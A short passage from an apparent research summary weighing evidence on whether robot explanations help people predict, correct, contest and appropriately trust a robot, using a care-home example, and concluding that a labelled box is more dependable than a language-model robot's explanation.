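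The best-supported claim is that explanations help people predict what a robot will do, although the experiments measured how well people understood a simple robot, not whether they could foresee its next action. On correcting the robot, there is good evidence that people like timely reports and feel more in control, but little evidence that they catch more mistakes. The research on contesting decisions is mostly about how to reduce blame, and reducing blame could make the father less likely to pursue a fair complaint. The experiments don't show that explanations help people trust a robot only as much as it deserves, and some give reason to fear that explanations make this harder.

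The experiments also tested few explanations in which a robot run by a language model tells someone how it interpreted a disputed word. Until researchers test more of these, a care home has more reason to rely on a labelled box than on the robot's explanation of why it filled the box.
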